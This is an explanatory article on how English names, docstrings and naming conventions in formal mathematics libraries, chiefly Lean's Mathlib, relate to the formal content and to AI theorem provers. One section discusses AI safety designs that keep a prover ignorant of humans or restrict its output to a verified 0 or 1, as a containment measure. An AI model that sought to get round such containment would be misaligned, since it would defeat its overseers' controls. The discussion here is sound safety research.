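# English names and docstrings in formal mathematics libraries: what they tell a theorem prover

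## Why a proof checker ignores the words in a formal library

A formal mathematics library is a collection of definitions and theorems written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step of every proof. People write these libraries with a proof assistant, such as Coq (recently renamed Rocq), Isabelle or Lean, which tracks what remains to be proved and rejects any step that does not follow. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that Mathlib, Lean's central library, has hundreds of thousands of theorems. Mathematicians use Mathlib in their own work, and engineers use it to train AI systems to write proofs, because Lean automatically accepts or rejects each attempt and a training procedure can use that result directly as a reward.

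Mathlib's theorems also have names containing recognisable English words, and many have a docstring, a short prose explanation above the formal text. The part of Lean that checks proofs ignores what these words mean. A prover (any system that writes proofs automatically, now usually a language model) works on text and may well use their meaning.

### From source text to the kernel

Lean is a programming language that uses the same notation for programs, mathematical objects, theorems and proofs. The following file is complete and does not depend on Mathlib.

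```lean
/-- Twice a number: the number added to itself. -/
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

/-- Doubling a sum gives the sum of the doubles. -/
theorem double_add (a b : Nat) :
    double (a + b) = double a + double b := by
  unfold double
  omega
```

The file contains a definition, `double`, and a theorem, `double_add`. Both are declarations, the general term for named items in a library. The lines between `/--` and `-/` are docstrings. The letters `n`, `a` and `b` are bound variables, placeholders that have no meaning outside their declaration, and `Nat` is the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

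After the word `by` comes the proof, here a list of two tactics. A tactic is an instruction that turns the current goal into simpler goals or finishes it off. Between one tactic and the next Lean holds a proof state, the list of goals still open together with the facts available for each, and it can print that state as text. At the start of this proof the state is:

```
a b : Nat
⊢ double (a + b) = double a + double b
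```

The goal follows the sign `⊢`. The tactic `unfold double` replaces the name with its definition, which leaves `a + b + (a + b) = a + a + (b + b)`. Then `omega`, a built-in procedure for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, proves this equation. A human author sees these states in an editor window. Many provers work in the same loop, receiving each state as a string and producing the next tactic as a string.

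Before Lean checks a proof, a step called elaboration turns the source text into complete terms that spell out everything the author left to context. For instance, `a + b` becomes the function `HAdd.hAdd` applied to six arguments. The last two are `a` and `b`, and the other four specify the types and which addition the author meant. Elaboration also resolves short names to full ones. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023), which presents a toolkit for extracting training data from Lean, gives the example of `mod_self`, which authors write for the theorem whose full name in the older Lean 3 is `nat.mod_self`. Tactics also run during elaboration and produce a proof term, a single expression that records the whole argument.

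In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. A small program called the kernel checks the proof by working out the term's type and comparing it with the statement. If they agree, the theorem enters the library. The check is the same whether a person, a tactic or a language model produced the term, and a bug in a tactic cannot let a false theorem through as long as the kernel is sound.

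### The same theorem without its names

Here is the file again, with a meaningless string in place of every name that its author chose and with both docstrings deleted.

```lean
def xq7 (v1 : Nat) : Nat := v1 + v1

theorem k03 (v1 v2 : Nat) :
    xq7 (v1 + v2) = xq7 v1 + xq7 v2 := by
  unfold xq7
  omega
```

The kernel accepts this file just as it accepted the first. Docstrings make no difference because Lean stores them in a separate table for editors and documentation websites and doesn't pass them to the kernel. The declaration that the kernel receives consists of a name, a statement and a term. It includes the names of bound variables, but only as labels for display. Inside the term, each use of a bound variable is a number that counts outwards to the place that introduced it, so `n + n` and `v1 + v1` are the same expression.

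The kernel does use declaration names, since it has to look up the definition of `xq7` when that name appears in the theorem. But it only checks whether two names are the same, and the results don't change if someone consistently replaces one identifier with another everywhere it occurs. This can be stated as a small theorem. Let ρ be a map from names to names that never sends two different names to the same one. If the kernel, given a library E, accepts the term *t* as a proof of the statement *T*, then given the renamed library ρ(E) it accepts ρ(*t*) as a proof of ρ(*T*). This holds because each rule of the kernel at most tests names for equality, and ρ preserves both equality and difference. Without the condition on ρ, `double` and some other definition could both become `xq7`, and the kernel would reject the later one as a duplicate.

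There are two practical exceptions. Lean's current kernel has fast built-in arithmetic for `Nat` and finds it by name, so a renaming program must keep the names of `Nat` and some of its operations. Elaboration is more sensitive to names than the kernel is. Lean lets an author write `h.symm` for `Eq.symm h`, and it recovers the full name from the type of `h`. A renaming program must handle this kind of shorthand if it edits source files, but not if it edits elaborated terms.

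A wrong name affects the kernel's check no more than an empty one does. Suppose the first definition were named `square` but its body were still `n + n`. The theorem would then read `square (a + b) = square a + square b`, which is false of actual squares (if *a* and *b* are both 1, the two sides are 4 and 2). Lean would still correctly accept it, because its formal content is a true fact about doubling, but a reader who trusted the name would come away with a false belief.

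*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), a paper on what a proof about a program can guarantee, gives four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof of safety makes the deployed system safe. One is a sound verifier. Another is adequate mathematical definitions, because otherwise the proved statement may be true without expressing what people mean by safety. The kernel cannot check whether the definitions are adequate, so people have to compare the formal text with what was intended, which is slow work. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a recent theorem of Peter Scholze's, expert mathematicians needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean, as Tan recounts.

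### Code as two channels

*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes this division in software, where source code combines an algorithmic channel and a natural-language channel. The algorithmic channel specifies what the computer executes. The natural-language channel, chiefly identifiers and comments, explains the code's purpose to other people and has no effect on how the program runs. In the paper's example, a programmer who sees and trusts the function name `quicksort` need not step through the code to learn that it sorts. A formal proof is itself a kind of program, so the account applies to formal libraries with little change. The formal structure of the terms is the algorithmic channel, and names, docstrings and comments are the natural-language channel.

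Casalnuovo and colleagues use probability to describe how machines and human readers interpret code differently. A programmer has a meaning *m* in mind and writes a text ℓ, which has a natural-language part and an algorithmic part. For the machine, one interpretation of ℓ has probability 1. A human reader seldom works out the full meaning and instead guesses it from cues, which gives a distribution *p*(*m*′ | ℓ) over possible meanings *m*′. Good names and familiar constructions raise the probability of the intended meaning, and odd ones lower it. Consistent renaming leaves the machine's interpretation unchanged but removes cues that human readers and language models use to guess the meaning.

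The English in a formal library can carry information that the formal code lacks. A program may store both usernames and passwords as strings of characters, so they have the same type and only the variable names distinguish them. Similarly, in formal mathematics, a function from real numbers to real numbers might represent a voltage over time or the price of wheat. If the author added no formal structure to mark the difference, only the name records it.

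Names and code structure also constrain each other. Programmers choose them together, according to shared habits, so only a few of the many ways to express a meaning occur in practice. Someone who has seen enough code can therefore predict either one from the other. A theorem-proving model that does better with informative names may likewise be using them only as a shortcut to formal facts that it could have worked out from the definitions, so its success need not involve any knowledge of the world outside mathematics.

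*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) restates the two channels for language models and uses renaming to separate them in tests on ordinary code. The new names include neutral placeholders such as `var1`, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, and names that imply the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds.

### Where a prover has to deal in names

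Unlike the kernel, a prover cannot ignore names, because most proofs use earlier results and tactics refer to those results by name. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the theorem `gcd_self`, which states that the greatest common divisor of *n* and *n* is *n*. Its proof includes the tactic `rewrite mod_self`, which uses the fact that *n* leaves remainder 0 when divided by itself. To write that line, a prover must both identify a useful theorem and produce the exact string `mod_self`.

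Premise selection means choosing, from a large library, the few earlier results likely to help with the current goal. It is hard because there are many candidates and each step uses very few. The Lean 3 version of Mathlib from which Yang and colleagues drew their data had 130,262 definitions and theorems that a proof might cite. A proof may use only what its file has imported or already defined, which leaves an average of about 33,000 candidates. A tactic that cites any of them cites about two.

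A prover that receives only the proof state must rely on associations it learned in training between kinds of goals and theorem names such as `mod_self`. The wording of the names could plausibly help here. Mathlib's naming rules build a theorem's name from the pieces of its statement, so a model might correctly guess the name of a theorem it was never trained on, which it could not do with an arbitrary name like `k03`. Provers with a separate search component, such as the one Yang and colleagues built, first retrieve candidate premises and give them to the model along with the state, so the model depends less on memory.

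### Why the question matters for AI safety

Some researchers would like advanced AI systems to know as little as possible about people, because they think a system that has never learned much about people is far from being able to manipulate them. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urged caution about designs for general AI that rely on models of humans, and asked for more work on approaches that don't. But human supervision of a system's reasoning tends to teach the system about its supervisors, so a designer who insists on keeping the system ignorant of people gives up some oversight.

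Formal mathematics seems well suited to training a prover with almost no human text. The axioms of set theory do not mention people, computers or the planet, and the kernel can check a proof without trusting its source. The AI Alignment Forum post *squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal...* sketches how one might train such a prover, starting from ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory. People type in definitions of common concepts, each in terms of simpler ones (the gradient through limits, limits through epsilon and delta, the real numbers through Dedekind cuts), but supply no proofs. The model trains by trying to prove or disprove random well-formed statements. The purpose is to help with AI research by answering questions such as whether a given program will behave in a given way.

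One design option is to train a prover only in a formal environment and treat its ignorance of the world as an additional barrier against harm. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky discusses a similar idea through an imaginary dialogue. Alice, who wants to build a safe question-answering machine, suggests not telling it about humans, but Bob replies that it may deduce a great deal from its own code. They settle on a machine that sends proofs of theorems chosen in advance to a verifier, which outputs a single 0 or 1. Bob agrees that this might work but complains that the machine is now useless for averting the larger danger. The safety of this final design comes mostly from its restricted output and depends little on what the machine knows.

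Other proposals that rely on formal proof do not depend on keeping the AI ignorant. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a framework in which a verifier checks an AI system, or its output, against a safety specification and a model of the world. The framework is explicitly independent of how developers produced the AI and how they contain it, so training the AI only on formal material would be optional.

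For a designer who wants to keep English out of a prover's training data, much depends on what "formal" covers. Bare axioms and definitions contain none, but a model trained on Mathlib's source files as text also trains on their names, docstrings and comments, some of which refer to physics, probability and computing. Program code has the same problem, so a cautious designer would have to strip its variable names too. The concern applies to systems trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues built their prover by further training ByT5, a language model that had already learned from a large body of web text, which contains far more English than Mathlib does.

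What a learner could get from the English in a formal library is a separate question from what provers have been shown to use. The first depends on which words are there, how much they convey about the world, and whether a system with no other source of English could make sense of them. Answering the second takes experiments that change the words and leave the mathematics alone. Neither answer settles the other. A docstring about heat flow may be informative, but a prover that never receives docstrings can't learn from it. A prover may also depend heavily on the string `mod_self` but treat it only as a label for a fact about remainders.

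## Reading a Mathlib name

The theorem name `mod_self` is also a short description, in which `mod` means the remainder operation and `self` means that both arguments are the same. Mathlib's contributors build most theorem names this way, using a limited set of words and following written rules. Few people could memorise the names one by one, since the library had over 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions by September 2026, according to *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026).

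### The rules

The Lean community's *Mathlib naming conventions* begins with capitalization, which shows what kind of object a name refers to. Names of types and propositions capitalize every word and have no underscores, as in `Group` or `IsClosed`. Theorem names are lowercase, with underscores between the parts, as in `mul_comm`. Most other names, such as those of functions that return a number, start with a lowercase letter and capitalize later words, as in `toFun`. A function's name follows the style of what the function returns, so `IsClosed`, which takes a set and returns the proposition that the set is closed, starts with a capital.

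A capitalised name usually loses only its first capital when it becomes part of a theorem's name. For example, `IsClosed` becomes `isClosed` in `isClosed_Icc`, the theorem that the interval `Icc a b` (all points from *a* to *b*, ends included) is closed. `Icc` is one of a few exceptions that keep their capital.

Contributors argued about these details when they moved Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4. In Buzzard's thread *naming conventions* (2022), Jannis Limperg suggested that each component keep its own capitals, which would give names like `LE_Iff_Eq_Or_LT` and make the spelling fully predictable. Mario Carneiro preferred `le_iff_eq_or_lt`. He wrote that "Naming conventions are for humans, not machines" and argued that a good convention must therefore allow exceptions.

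A dictionary then turns symbols into words. These are some of its entries:

| Symbol | Word in a name | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| `+`, `*`, `^` | `add`, `mul`, `pow` | |
| `-` | `neg` or `sub` | `neg` for −*a*, `sub` for *a* − *b* |
| `<`, `≤` | `lt`, `le` | |
| `=`, `≠` | `eq`, `ne` | authors often omit `eq` |
| `∈` | `mem` | |
| `↔` | `iff` | authors sometimes omit it |
| `→` | `of` | conclusion first, hypotheses after |

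The word for an infix operation goes between the words for its arguments, so −*a* \* −*b* becomes `neg_mul_neg`. Comparisons with zero have short forms such as `pos` for "greater than zero" and `neg` for "less than zero", so `neg` can mean either negation or "less than zero". For example, `mul_neg` is the equation *a* \* −*b* = −(*a* \* *b*), while `mul_neg_of_pos_of_neg` is the fact that a positive number times a negative number is negative. A reader needs the rest of the name and some knowledge of arithmetic to tell which meaning applies.

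A theorem's name usually describes its conclusion. When that would be ambiguous, the author adds some of the hypotheses, each after `of`, in the order the theorem takes them. For example, a theorem of the form A → B → C is named `C_of_A_of_B`.

Some endings name a familiar property instead of spelling out a formula. The theorem `mul_comm` states that *a* \* *b* = *b* \* *a*. A literal name, `mul_eq_mul`, would fit many other equations. Endings such as `assoc` and `cancel` work similarly, and `left` and `right` distinguish variants of the same result. The ending `injective` means that a function never gives the same output for two different inputs, and the shorter `inj` is preferably used for the two-way form, *f x* = *f y* ↔ *x* = *y*.

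The part before the last dot is a namespace, a prefix that groups related declarations. It may name a type, as in `Nat.pred_succ`, or a logical operation, as in `And.comm`. It may also come from the theorem's main hypothesis, which lets authors use shorthand such as `h.symm`.

These rules favour structure over tradition, so many theorems that mathematicians name after a person have Mathlib names that don't mention that person. Holub (2025) asked on the Lean community's forum what to call a result about repeating patterns in lists, known as the Periodicity Lemma or the Fine and Wilf theorem. It states that if a list has periods *p* and *q*, and its length is at least *p* + *q* − gcd(*p*, *q*), then gcd(*p*, *q*) is also a period. Robin Arnez replied that Mathlib usually names theorems structurally so that people can find them, and suggested `HasPeriod.gcd`. That name indicates the conclusion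 but omits Fine, Wilf and the condition on the length.

Some theorem names are exceptions and include a person's name. Wilson's theorem, that (*p* − 1)! leaves remainder −1 modulo a prime *p*, appears in Mathlib as `ZMod.wilsons_lemma`. People's names also appear in definitions. The property `IsNoetherian` is named after Emmy Noether, and a theorem about it will normally have `isNoetherian` in its name.

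### Five names, word by word

Here are five Mathlib names with their statements, leaving out the lines that declare the variables:

```lean
lt_of_le_of_ne :
  a ≤ b → a ≠ b → a < b
mul_left_cancel :
  a * b = a * c → b = c
MonoidHom.toOneHom_injective :
  Function.Injective MonoidHom.toOneHom
ZMod.pow_card_sub_one_eq_one :
  a ≠ 0 → a ^ (p - 1) = 1
Affine.Simplex.dist_circumcenter_eq_circumradius :
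  dist (s.points i) s.circumcenter = s.circumradius
```

The first name, `lt_of_le_of_ne`, is almost a full statement of its theorem. `lt` is the conclusion and each `of` introduces a hypothesis, so the name reads "less than, from less-or-equal and not-equal". It omits the variables, but there is only one sensible way to put them in. It also omits the setting, which is any partial order, so the theorem applies to sets under inclusion as well as to numbers.

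No part of the name `mul_left_cancel` corresponds to the conclusion *b* = *c*. To write out the statement, the reader has to know that "cancelling on the left" means removing an equal left-hand factor from both sides, because the dictionary of symbols explains only `mul`, as multiplication. The name also doesn't indicate which structures allow cancellation. The integers allow it only if the factor *a* is not zero, and a separate theorem covers that case.

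To understand the third name, a reader needs the definitions behind it. A `MonoidHom` is a function that preserves both multiplication and the element 1, and a `OneHom` is a function that preserves 1. The function `toOneHom` turns a `MonoidHom` into a `OneHom` by dropping the information that it preserves multiplication. The theorem states that `toOneHom` sends different `MonoidHom`s to different `OneHom`s. A reader can work this out from the name and the definitions, but might wrongly infer that the theorem is limited to monoids, whose multiplication is associative. The statement assumes only a multiplication with a 1, not associativity.

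The fourth is Fermat's little theorem. `ZMod` is the type of integers modulo a given number, `card` is short for cardinality, and the remaining words give "power, cardinality minus one, equals one". The formula has *p* where the name has `card`, because `ZMod p` has *p* elements. The name omits the conditions that *p* is prime and *a* is not zero. If *p* is not prime, the claim can fail, since 2³ leaves remainder 0 modulo 4. Names also have no brackets, so `pow_card_sub_one` could mean either *a*ᵖ⁻¹ or *a*ᵖ − 1. The Lean community concedes that its conventions cannot mark such distinctions. A reader who recognises Fermat's theorem will choose the right grouping at once, using knowledge that the name does not contain.

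The last name also relies on what the reader already knows. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) gives its Lean 3 form as an example of a name made from coded mathematical phrases. A simplex is the generalisation of a triangle to any dimension, and its circumcenter is the centre of the sphere through its corners. The name reads "distance circumcenter equals circumradius", which leaves out the other end of the distance. Anyone who learned school geometry fills in "from each corner". A system that knew only the naming rules could not do so, though it could read the corner in the theorem's statement, where it appears as `s.points i`.

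### Names that users can guess

The Lean community says the rules are meant to help users guess a theorem's name, or find it with autocomplete after typing the first few letters. The *Library Style Guidelines* for Lean 2, whose sample file header is dated 2015, state this purpose in almost the same words. They also include the rule about `of`, the preference for describing conclusions, and many of the same examples. One difference is that Lean 2 had `mul.comm` where Mathlib now has `mul_comm`. The core of the convention is therefore older than the language models now trained on it.

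Authors can also change a name when they find a better one. Under the Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines* for Mathlib, the old name normally stays as a deprecated alias, which maintainers may delete after six months. A model trained on an older copy of the library will have learned some names that no longer exist.

A language model that guesses a name can also produce one that follows every rule but belongs to no theorem. *AIProver* (2026) presents an agent that translates mathematical research into Lean. Its instructions warn against inventing lemma names and require the agent to search the library whenever it is not certain that a name exists in exactly that form.

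Mizar, one of the oldest proof assistants, has a large library without descriptive theorem names. A theorem there has a label such as `XBOOLE_1:25`, which means number 25 in the article `XBOOLE_1`. The article's name hints at Boolean operations on sets, but the label doesn't otherwise describe the theorem, so a person or a prover must look it up or remember it. Mizar still names mathematical concepts in English, so its theorem statements contain words such as `finite` and `Function`.

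### Predicting the name from the statement

If a program could always work out a theorem's name from its statement, the name would add no information for a system that already has the statement. Two research groups trained models to predict names from statements, in 2020 and 2021.

*Deep Generation of Coq Lemma Names Using Elaborated Terms* (Nie, Palmskog and colleagues, 2020) presents Roosterize, a program that generates lemma names for Coq's Mathematical Components libraries, whose maintainers enforce strict conventions. Names there are very terse. In `extprod_mulgA`, for example, the final `A` stands for associativity. The researchers trained neural networks on 8,861 lemmas and tested them on 1,320 others. A network could receive a statement in up to three forms: the text as typed, the syntax tree that Coq builds when it parses the text, and the elaborated term. It then produced a name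 piece by piece, either choosing each piece from its training vocabulary or copying it from the input.

The best version used the statement as typed together with a trimmed elaborated term. For 18.0% of the test lemmas, the real name was among its first five suggestions. Without the copying step, the same network reached only 1.7%, so most of its successes depended on pieces that were already in the statement. Many of these pieces occur in only one file, so a network could not have learned them from other files. Elaboration helped because it replaces notation with names whose parts the network can copy. For instance, the Coq symbol `=i` becomes `eq_mem`. Adding the syntax tree as a third input made the results slightly worse, which Nie and colleagues attribute to its overlap with the typed text.

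These scores are harsh because they count a suggestion as correct only if every character matches. Nie and colleagues also ran Roosterize on a separate library of 690 lemmas, where its first suggestion matched the existing name 36 times. The library's maintainer commented on 150 of the other suggestions and judged a fifth of them good. For example, he preferred `supp_kfilter` to the existing `supp_kfilt`. Many of the poor suggestions were too generic.

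Han and colleagues trained a Lean 3 prover on nine additional tasks, which they called PACT. One was theorem naming, in which the model receives a theorem's statement and has to produce its name. The training data had about 32,000 examples. They tested the model on roughly 2,800 theorems added to Mathlib in the five weeks after they collected their data. Its first guess was exactly right for 20.1% of them, and one of its first 16 guesses was right for 30.0%. When they inspected the wrong guesses, they found that these were often reasonable alternatives, but they did not report how often.

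The PACT figure is not directly comparable with Roosterize's, because the libraries differ and the Lean model was much larger and had already trained on web text and mathematical papers. The nine tasks together raised the share of proved theorems from 32% to 48%, but the experiment doesn't show whether learning to name theorems makes a model better at proving them, because Han and colleagues always trained on naming together with six other tasks and never removed it alone.

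Arnez (2025), in *automatic spelling generation & comparison*, later used rules instead of a trained model. His program spells out a theorem's full statement according to the naming convention and compares the result with the existing name. Judging by his examples, he ran it on Lean's own libraries, such as those for lists, arrays and bit vectors.

| How the existing name compares with the generated one | Theorems | Share |
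|---|---|---|
| Identical | 898 | 6% |
| Some of the generated words, in the same order | 9,489 | 62% |
| The same, after ignoring words the program never generates | 3,072 | 20% |
| Some of the generated words in another order, after ignoring such words | 446 | 3% |
| No match | 1,462 | 10% |

Exact matches are rarer here than in PACT, but about two thirds of the names use only words that the program could derive from the statement. Authors mostly shorten the full description. One generated name had 27 parts after its namespace, and the author kept only two of them, `toListModel_updateCell`. If the full description has *k* parts and the author keeps some of them in order, there are at most 2^*k* possible names, so the choice adds at most *k* bits to what the statement already contains. The choice may show a reader which part of the statement the author thought important, but it introduces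 no new words.

The third row of the table is harder to interpret. The ignored words are mostly conventional ones such as `self`, `left`, `right` and `congr`, which also describe the statement's form, but some could come from outside mathematics. The last row probably overstates how many names depart from their statements, because Arnez's program misses some details of the convention. He also doubted that the program would suit Mathlib without changes, because some of Mathlib's conventions differ.

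Some of the mismatches were mistakes in the library. Arnez listed `List.exists_mem_nil`, for example, because it lacked the word `not`. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, confirmed that all the names on his list were wrong and corrected them. Lean had accepted all of these theorems despite their incorrect names.

### The words that a statement cannot supply

The experiments measure how well a model can predict a theorem's name from a statement that already contains English words. For example, the PACT model correctly guessed `quotient_map.surjective` for a theorem that essentially states `quotient_map f → function.surjective f`, which contains every word of the name. If someone renamed `quotient_map` to `xq7` everywhere, the same rules would give `xq7.surjective`. The predictable part of a theorem's name therefore repeats English from the definitions, and a system that already has the statement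 learns almost nothing more about the world from it.

The unpredictable part of a name can carry outside knowledge. In "Wilson's theorem", for example, no property of factorials leads to the word "Wilson". Such words are far more common in the names of definitions, because whoever writes a definition has to name something new and cannot assemble the name from symbols. Mathlib's `Ultrafilter` and `Germ` are metaphors from everyday objects, and its `Martingale`, a kind of random process, is named after a betting strategy, although its formal definition does not mention gambling. Even these names are not completely independent of the formal content, since a network that could not read names has recovered many symbol names from how the symbols were used. But recovering a familiar name this way requires earlier examples of that name attached to similar structure.

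AI agents that write Lean now receive the same naming rules as people. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) used a team of language-model agents to formalize a central theorem about matrix-product states, which physicists use to describe chains of quantum particles. The instructions for the agent that tidies the code include a list of Mathlib's naming words, the rule "No creative or abbreviated names", and a requirement to rename any declaration that breaks the pattern. If agents follow such instructions, their theorem names should contain few words that the statements lack.

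Even with the rule, definitions need new words. Another agent in the same system translates Lean names into ordinary mathematical prose. An example in its instructions translates `SameMPV` as two objects having the same "monopole-point-value", or whatever the standard term is. MPV stands for matrix-product vector in the paper by Lu and colleagues, so the three letters were not enough to recover the term, even in instructions written for that project.

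## Listing the English in the library and what it says about the world

Each new definition adds a word or two to Mathlib's vocabulary. Full sentences appear only in the prose around the declarations, and a few of them are about quantum experiments, operating systems or the people who wrote the file. Whether this text could teach a prover anything depends on where it is, how much there is, and how much of its content is missing from the formal statements.

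### Where the prose is

A Mathlib file opens with a comment giving the copyright holder, licence and authors. The imports follow, listing other files by module name, and then a module docstring describes the file as a whole. The rest of the file consists of declarations, with docstrings, headings and comments among them. The requirements in the table come from the Lean community's *Documentation style* and Lean's library style guidelines. A structure, in the sixth row, is a definition that bundles several items, called fields.

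| Place | Typical content | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening comment | Copyright, licence, authors' names | Yes |
| Module name | Subject and topic, as in `Mathlib.NumberTheory.Padics.PadicVal` | Every file has one |
| Module docstring | Title, summary, design notes, references, search keywords | Yes, though some parts are optional |
| Section heading | A phrase about the declarations below it | No |
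| Docstring | The mathematical meaning of one declaration | For definitions and major theorems |
| Docstring on a field | The meaning of one part of a structure | Expected |
| Ordinary comment | Unfinished work, technical notes, steps of a proof | No, but encouraged |
| Deprecation message | What to use instead of an old declaration | If there is no direct replacement |
| Error message | What went wrong in a tactic or a style check | No |
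| Bibliography file | Authors and titles of cited works | For each work cited |
| Overview pages | Longer explanations of a whole theory | No |

The module docstring has the most varied text. The Lean community's sample comes from a file on the *p*-adic norm, which measures the size of a fraction by how often a prime *p* divides it. It cites a textbook by F. Q. Gouvêa and a paper by R. Y. Lewis, and its keywords include three spellings of "p-adic" for text searches. Elsewhere a citation may be only a key such as `gouvea1997`, which still contains a surname and a year.

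Deprecation and error messages are strings in the code that Lean prints when they apply, so deleting every comment from a file doesn't remove them.

Module names reflect how people divide up mathematics. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares three groupings of Mathlib's contents: by folder, by the prefixes of declaration names, and by which items depend on each other most. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no relation, folders and name prefixes agreed at 0.71, but these human groupings matched the dependencies at only 0.34. A folder name such as `NumberTheory` therefore probably carries some information about human classification that a reader could not recover from the proofs.

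### What the automatic checks enforce

Mathlib's maintainers enforce some of these rules with linters, programs that inspect the source and print a warning when it breaks a rule. *2025 Lean Together linter talk* (Testa, 2025) distinguishes syntax linters, which run after every command in a file, from environment linters, which run on demand and examine only the final state.

The strictest checks apply to the top of the file. Mathlib's *The "header" linter* requires the copyright line to begin with `Copyright (c) 20`, the licence line to have a fixed wording, and the authors line not to end in a full stop or contain the word "and". The linter also warns if anything other than a module docstring follows the imports. In July 2024, the maintainers' own example header failed. *copyright header line lint* (van de Meent, 2024) reported that it began with `Author:`, where the program accepted only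 `Authors:`, and ended with a full stop.

A linter named `docBlame` runs by default and lists definitions that lack a docstring. The corresponding linter for theorems, `docBlameThm`, runs only when a contributor asks for it, as in the Lean 3 edition of Mathlib. When Lewis (2019) presented the first draft of the rules in *documentation requirements*, he asked whether to require docstrings on all public lemmas instead of just "major theorems". The rule still covers only major theorems. Linters cannot identify which theorems are major, so enforcing the rule depends on the people who review contributions.

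Some smaller checks cover docstrings and names. Authors often add a prime to a name when the obvious one is taken, as in `foo'`. Mathlib's *The "docPrime" linter* describes a warning for any such declaration without a docstring, because readers need an explanation of the prime. A file lists older cases as temporary exceptions. The linter in Mathlib's *The "DocString" style linter* checks how docstrings are formatted and flags empty ones. Mathlib's *Style linters* lists checks on declaration names, including one for double underscores.

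All of these programs check whether text is present and correctly formatted, but not whether it is true or relevant. The Lean community even allows docstrings to "lie slightly about the actual implementation" as long as they convey the mathematics. Its example is `padicValRat`, which takes the number of times *p* divides a fraction's numerator and subtracts the number of times it divides the denominator. The docstring also says that the result defaults to 0 if the fraction is 0 or *p* is 1. The Lean definition has no separate clause for those cases, because the functions it calls already produce the zeros.

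### How much text there is

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted 2.36 million lines of source and 254,173 declarations in Mathlib. Two counts from earlier that year are higher, even though the library keeps growing.

| Count | Version of Mathlib | Declarations | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asher and Pellegrino | Revision for Lean 4.35.0 | 254,173 | Theorems, definitions, instances and types that an author wrote |
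| Li and colleagues | 2 February 2026 | 308,129 | Also automatically generated copies |
| Kurgan and colleagues | Versions 4.27 to 4.29 | about 351,000 | Everything that the documentation website could display |

The difference comes from automatically generated declarations. When an author proves a theorem about multiplication and tags it `to_additive`, Lean generates the matching theorem about addition. Li and colleagues count the copy as a separate declaration with its own proof. Asher and Pellegrino exclude it, along with aliases and metaprogramming, the code that implements tactics and linters. Kurgan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TheoremGraph*, exclude the helper declarations that Lean creates internally but keep tactic objects and unnamed instances. An instance registers a fact, such as "the integers form a ring", for automatic use.

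The smallest count is the most suitable for an inventory of what people wrote. It is too small for an inventory of the names a prover might meet, because it omits generated names such as `add_comm`, which is as readable as `mul_comm`. The 2.36 million lines do not measure the amount of English either, because they include code, comments and blank lines. No one seems to have published the share of Mathlib's declarations that have a docstring, or the share of its text that is comments. The first would be easy to obtain, since Lean stores docstrings in a table that a program can read.

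*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) found 1,684 hand-written theorems in Mathlib whose docstrings call them by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" or "the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality". In 1,098 of these, the name refers to a person. The docstrings often give a person's name that the naming rules keep out of the identifier. About 3,205 theorems are listed as main results in module docstrings, and few theorems are in both groups. Both groups are tiny compared with the library's quarter of a million declarations.

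A theorem's fame depends on mathematicians, but it can be partly predicted from the formal text. Gangloff trained a simple statistical model to pick out named theorems from measurements of each statement and proof, without using the theorem's name. Given one named and one unnamed theorem from the same subfield, the model ranked the named one higher 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the measurements were language models' estimates of how predictable the statement was, so the 83% does not come from the formal text alone. But one measurement that needs no language model, the height of the tree of earlier results below the theorem, gave 71% on its own. The docstring mainly adds the name itself, and a name like "Cauchy–Schwarz" contains two surnames but no other information about the people.

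### Three grades of passage

One way to tell whether a passage describes the world is to ask whether it could still be false if every definition and proof in the file were correct. This test is more useful than counting words from outside mathematics, which would treat a surname and a sentence about an experiment alike.

- **Label.** The passage only attaches a word to a formal item, so it is neither true nor false.
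- **Explanation.** The passage describes a formal item in English. It can be false, but anyone can find out by comparing it with the formal text.
- **Claim about the world.** The passage could be false even if it describes the formal text perfectly, and checking it takes evidence from outside the library.

Only a claim gives a reader information about the world that they could not get from mathematical reasoning. An explanation may still help a reader understand the formal text faster, and a label can help someone who already knows the word.

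### Quantum mechanics in an algebra file

Mathlib's *The Clauser-Horne-Shimony-Holt inequality and Tsirelson's inequality* has examples of all three. The inequality, CHSH for short, concerns an experiment in which two distant laboratories each choose one of two measurements. Every measurement gives +1 or −1. Write *A*₀ and *A*₁ for the possible results in one laboratory, *B*₀ and *B*₁ for those in the other, and let

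*S* = *A*₀*B*₀ + *A*₀*B*₁ + *A*₁*B*₀ − *A*₁*B*₁ = *A*₀(*B*₀ + *B*₁) + *A*₁(*B*₀ − *B*₁).

In a local hidden variable theory, all four results exist in advance and neither laboratory's choice affects the other's results. One of the brackets is then 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so *S* is 2 or −2 and its average over many runs cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics allows averages up to 2√2, about 2.83.

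The Mathlib file omits this physics from its formal statements to avoid depending on other parts of the library. The definition `IsCHSHTuple` takes four elements of an algebraic structure and requires twelve equations. Four have the form *A*₀² = 1, four have the form star *A*₀ = *A*₀ (for complex matrices, star means transposing and taking complex conjugates), and four have the form *A*₀*B*₀ = *B*₀*A*₀. If all multiplication in the structure commutes, these equations imply that *x* = 2 − *S* satisfies *x*² = 4*x*. The order on the structure makes squares like *x*² non-negative, so *x* is non-negative and *S* is at most 2. The other main theorem, `tsirelson_inequality`, drops the assumption that all multiplication commutes and proves that *S* is at most 2√2.

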